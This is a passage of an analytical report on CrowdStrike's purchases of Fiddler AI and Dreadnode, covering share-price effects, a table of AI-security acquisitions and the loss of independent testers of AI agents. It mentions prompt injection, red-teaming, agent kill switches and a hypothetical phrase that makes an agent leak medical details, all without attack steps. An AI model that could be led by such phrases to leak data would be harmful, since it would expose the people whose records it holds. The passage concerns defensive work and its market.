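The sums are large for the start-ups. Dreadnode's reported price is almost seven times the $14 million it raised, or fourteen times if The Tech Buzz is right. Fiddler's reported price is more than twelve times the $32 million it raised in 2021. These ratios don't measure the investors' profit, because investors in each funding round bought only part of the company and Fiddler also raised money in other rounds.

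Whether the prices are high depends on what the start-ups earn, which CrowdStrike hasn't disclosed. 24/7 Wall St. quotes George Kurtz, the chief executive, as saying that Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's existing agent-security product, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue "in its first year". Guardian had been on sale under that name for less than three months, so he was probably counting from the release of its predecessor, AIDR, in December 2025. CrowdStrike is paying a reported $495 million, about five times Guardian's yearly revenue, for two companies that will extend the product. If their products added 1% to CrowdStrike's recurring revenue, about $63 million a year, they would take nearly eight years to bring in the purchase price, before any costs.

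### The share price

CrowdStrike's shares closed at $244.68 on 3 November, up 1.19%. The rise added about $2.9 billion to the company's market value, about six times the $495 million it had reportedly agreed to pay. Ehsan found no evidence linking the rise to the announcements.

The purchases were too small for one day's trading to show what investors thought of them. If every investor had decided that the whole $495 million was wasted, the shares should have fallen by 0.2%, or about 48 cents. Ordinary trading easily hides a change of that size, since the shares had lost an average of about 0.65% a day in the four weeks before. CrowdStrike also announced the kill switch on 3 November, and the price could have moved because of that, because of the wider market or for no particular reason.

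To study share-price reactions, economists subtract the movement they would expect from the market as a whole, then check whether the remainder is unusually large for that share. The method works for a purchase that changes the size of a company, and CrowdStrike announced such a purchase three weeks later.

| Date | Share price | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October, record close | $278.86 | |
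| 3 November, close | $244.68 | −12.3% |
| 20 November, close | about $229.44 | −6.2% |
| 23 November, before the market opened | $211.60 | −7.8% |

When Kurtz spoke in Barcelona, the shares had more than doubled since the start of the year, but they were already well below their record and would have had to rise 14% to regain it. They began the year at about $469, or about $117 after adjusting for the four-for-one share split that CrowdStrike (2026) announced in June.

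On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% as investors worried about the financing of AI and the returns on it, according to The Next Web and Reuters. The Zscaler terms in Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026) value 1.135 CrowdStrike shares at $260.41, which implies a price of about $229.44 a share on 20 November. By then CrowdStrike's shares had lost several times the small amount they gained on 3 November.

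The fall on 23 November, reported in The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026), is much easier to explain. CrowdStrike is paying for Zscaler entirely in new shares, which will leave its existing shareholders with about 84.1% of the combined company. The offer is 34% above Zscaler's earlier price, which implies that Zscaler was worth about $33 billion before the offer, while CrowdStrike was worth about $235 billion. If the merger creates no extra value, CrowdStrike's existing shareholders will exchange all of a $235 billion company for 84.1% of a $268 billion one, a loss of about 4%.

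The share price fell by almost twice that in early trading, even though the quarterly results published that morning beat analysts' forecasts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) points to the new shares, the regulators' review and the risk of combining two large companies. Premarket prices come from relatively few trades, so $211.60 is a rough guide to the reaction.

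Zscaler's shares rose on the same news, and Rojas (2026) was still describing the opposite reactions on 5 December in *A $43.9 billion all-stock deal fuses two rival cyber firms*. The wider market had not recovered by then. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 on 4 December, slightly below its level after the November sell-off.

### Purchases since 2024

CrowdStrike joined a run of purchases that began before most companies used agents. These are some of the main ones:

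| Buyer | Start-up | Announced | Price | What the start-up's product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | Not disclosed | Tests AI models and filters their inputs and outputs |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $650–700 million (reported) | Scans models for malicious code and tests AI applications |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million (reported) | Watches and filters employees' use of AI tools |
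| Cato Networks | Aim Security | September 2025 | $300–350 million (reported) | Controls employees' and applications' use of AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million (announced by F5) | Attacks AI systems to test them and supplies guardrails |
| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million (reported) | Detects prompt injection and tests AI applications |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | September 2025 | About $260 million (reported) | Filters prompts and replies |
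| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Not disclosed | Attacks AI systems to test them |
| CrowdStrike | SGNL | January 2026 | About $740 million (reported) | Grants and withdraws access for people and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Seraphic | January 2026 | About $420 million (reported) | Secures web browsers |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | February 2026 | About $400 million (reported) | Controls add-ons, AI tools and other software on endpoints |
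| OpenAI | Promptfoo | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Tests AI applications, with open-source tools |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | November 2026 | About $400 million (reported) | Records and explains agents' activity |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | About $95 million (reported) | Attacks AI systems to test them |

The reported prices come from journalists' sources, who may have counted shares, bonuses and later payments differently, so small differences mean little. Fiddler's price is within the usual range. A price of $95 million for Dreadnode would be the lowest in the table by a wide margin, while $200 million would be close to the price of CalypsoAI, which does similar work. This makes The Tech Buzz's split somewhat more plausible, though Dreadnode could also have sold for less because it had fewer paying customers.

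In 2025 the buyers mostly wanted filters for the text that employees and applications exchange with models. Four of the deals came within about two weeks that September, and Check Point and CrowdStrike announced theirs on the same day. Buyers in 2026 focused more on which systems agents may enter, what software they may install and how they behave over a long task. SGNL and Seraphic were not AI-security start-ups in the narrow sense, but both are part of CrowdStrike's plans for controlling agents.

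If the press figures are right, CrowdStrike committed about $1.9 billion within 14 months to buying its five start-ups in the table, and Zscaler costs about 23 times that amount.

### Why large vendors buy

Buying companies saves time, as when CrowdStrike had a product only three months after announcing the Pangea purchase. Ehsan argues that the speed of the November purchases matters more than their price, because competitors are assembling the same set of tools. Palo Alto Networks, for example, already has tests for AI applications from Protect AI and endpoint controls from Koi.

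A large vendor can also sell a start-up's product to far more customers than the start-up could reach. CrowdStrike does this through Falcon Flex, a contract in which a customer commits to spending a total amount and chooses which products to spend it on. Ehsan reports that Flex customers accounted for more than $2.29 billion of annual recurring revenue by early November, about double the figure a year earlier. An insurance company with a Flex contract could try Falcon Observe without a new purchasing process.

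People who are good at attacking AI systems are scarce too, and buying Dreadnode brings in a whole team of them at once. This is a weaker reason for buying Fiddler, because CrowdStrike already records what happens on endpoints and could probably have developed much of Fiddler's tracing itself in another year or two. It developed its own gateway, and it developed the SafeMind models with NVIDIA.

Companies that build their own products avoid having to integrate bought ones, which come with their own data formats and consoles and may take engineers years to join together. CrowdStrike now has to integrate two start-ups while it prepares to absorb Zscaler, which has thousands of customers.

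### Why start-ups sell

A security start-up has to persuade each large customer to trust it with prompts, credentials and logs. Customers' security reviews can take months, and the start-up may run out of money before enough of them end in a sale. A large vendor selling the same product avoids much of this scrutiny and delay.

Start-ups also compete with features that large vendors include in other products. CrowdStrike gives Guardian customers its AI gateway at no separate charge, which makes it harder for other companies to sell them a basic one. AI model developers are also adding safety tests and filters, and OpenAI bought a testing company.

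Timing may have helped the owners of Fiddler and Dreadnode. Most of their payment is in cash, which does not lose value when CrowdStrike's shares fall. Zscaler's shareholders will receive a fixed number of shares, so the value of their payment can fall. Their offer was originally worth $260.41 per Zscaler share, but had dropped to about $240 in premarket trading on 23 November.

The start-ups Straiker and JetStream had not been bought and were still selling their own kill switches in 2026, although CrowdStrike's investment fund owns part of JetStream.

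### The case for one supplier

Suppose the insurance company tests its claims agent with one supplier's software, monitors it with another's and stops it with a third's. A test shows that a particular phrase makes the agent reveal medical details. Staff then have to write a rule for that phrase in the monitoring software and check that the agent has the same name in all three systems, so that they stop the right agent when an alert appears. With a single supplier, the test result, the alert and the stop command could all refer to one record of the agent. This would matter most at night, when the only person on duty may be a junior analyst who has never used the testing software.

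CrowdStrike makes a similar case for Zscaler under the heading "One Platform, One Data Layer, One Flex Contract". It plans to combine its record of what happens on computers with Zscaler's record of network connections, so that customers can follow an attack across both and SafeMind can train on the combined data. Kurtz sees a path to "the largest AI safety and security company the world has ever seen".

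The same announcement includes evidence that a merger isn't necessary. CrowdStrike and Zscaler already share more than 2,000 customers and have 16 integrations between their products. Separately owned suppliers can exchange alerts and agent identities if they agree on formats and maintain the connections. They may have less reason to do so once they sell competing products, which is why customers often prefer a single company that is solely responsible when a connection fails.

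### The case against

One objection is that layers from the same supplier may fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and monitoring each miss 10% of an agent's dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of the faults get past both, compared with 10% if they miss the same ones.

CrowdStrike plans to feed Dreadnode's findings into SafeMind, which should make Guardian better at recognising the attacks Dreadnode knows about. But a company that then tests Guardian with Dreadnode's software will mostly be repeating those attacks, so a good result will be weak evidence that Guardian can catch new ones. Testers who developed their methods independently are more likely to find attacks that both products miss.

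A single contract can also keep a weaker product in use. If the insurance company has already committed money through Flex, it only has to decide to use CrowdStrike's testing software, but it would need a new budget and another security review to buy a better product from a specialist. Kurtz calls the combined business "cybersecurity's operating system". Companies seldom change operating systems, and Falcon becomes harder to leave as the insurance company moves its agents' identities, traces and rules into it.

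### Fewer independent testers

At least seven companies in the table sold tests of AI systems before larger companies agreed to buy them. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike sell the protections that such tests are supposed to check, and OpenAI develops the models. If the Zscaler deal closes, CrowdStrike will own both Dreadnode and SPLX, and it may not keep two products that do much the same thing.

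A vendor has good reasons to look for weaknesses in its own product and repair them, but less reason to publish them. If Dreadnode's founders got past Guardian's filters as they once got past Proofpoint's, CrowdStrike would decide whether customers heard about it. If they published a weakness in a competitor's product instead, readers would suspect the report was marketing.

Vendors can also make independent testing difficult, though independent testers can be wrong. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, to keep it from publishing an assessment of Falcon. A judge refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released the results. When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew the assessment and admitted that it was inaccurate, partly because its testers had not switched on all of Falcon's protections.

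Accounting has faced the same conflict. After the Enron scandal, American law barred auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. No similar rule stops a company from both testing AI agents and selling products that protect them. A ban would have drawbacks, because vendors learn from attacking their own products.

Competition preserves some scrutiny, since Check Point's testers have good reason to look for holes in CrowdStrike's filters. Promptfoo's tools are open source, so other people can run and inspect them. Consultancies and academic researchers also test AI systems, and METR's investigation of the July break-in shows that outsiders can still do so in depth when a company agrees to give them access, as OpenAI did. Before signing a Flex contract, a customer could similarly ask for written permission to attack its own Guardian installation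 with third-party tools and to share the results with other customers.
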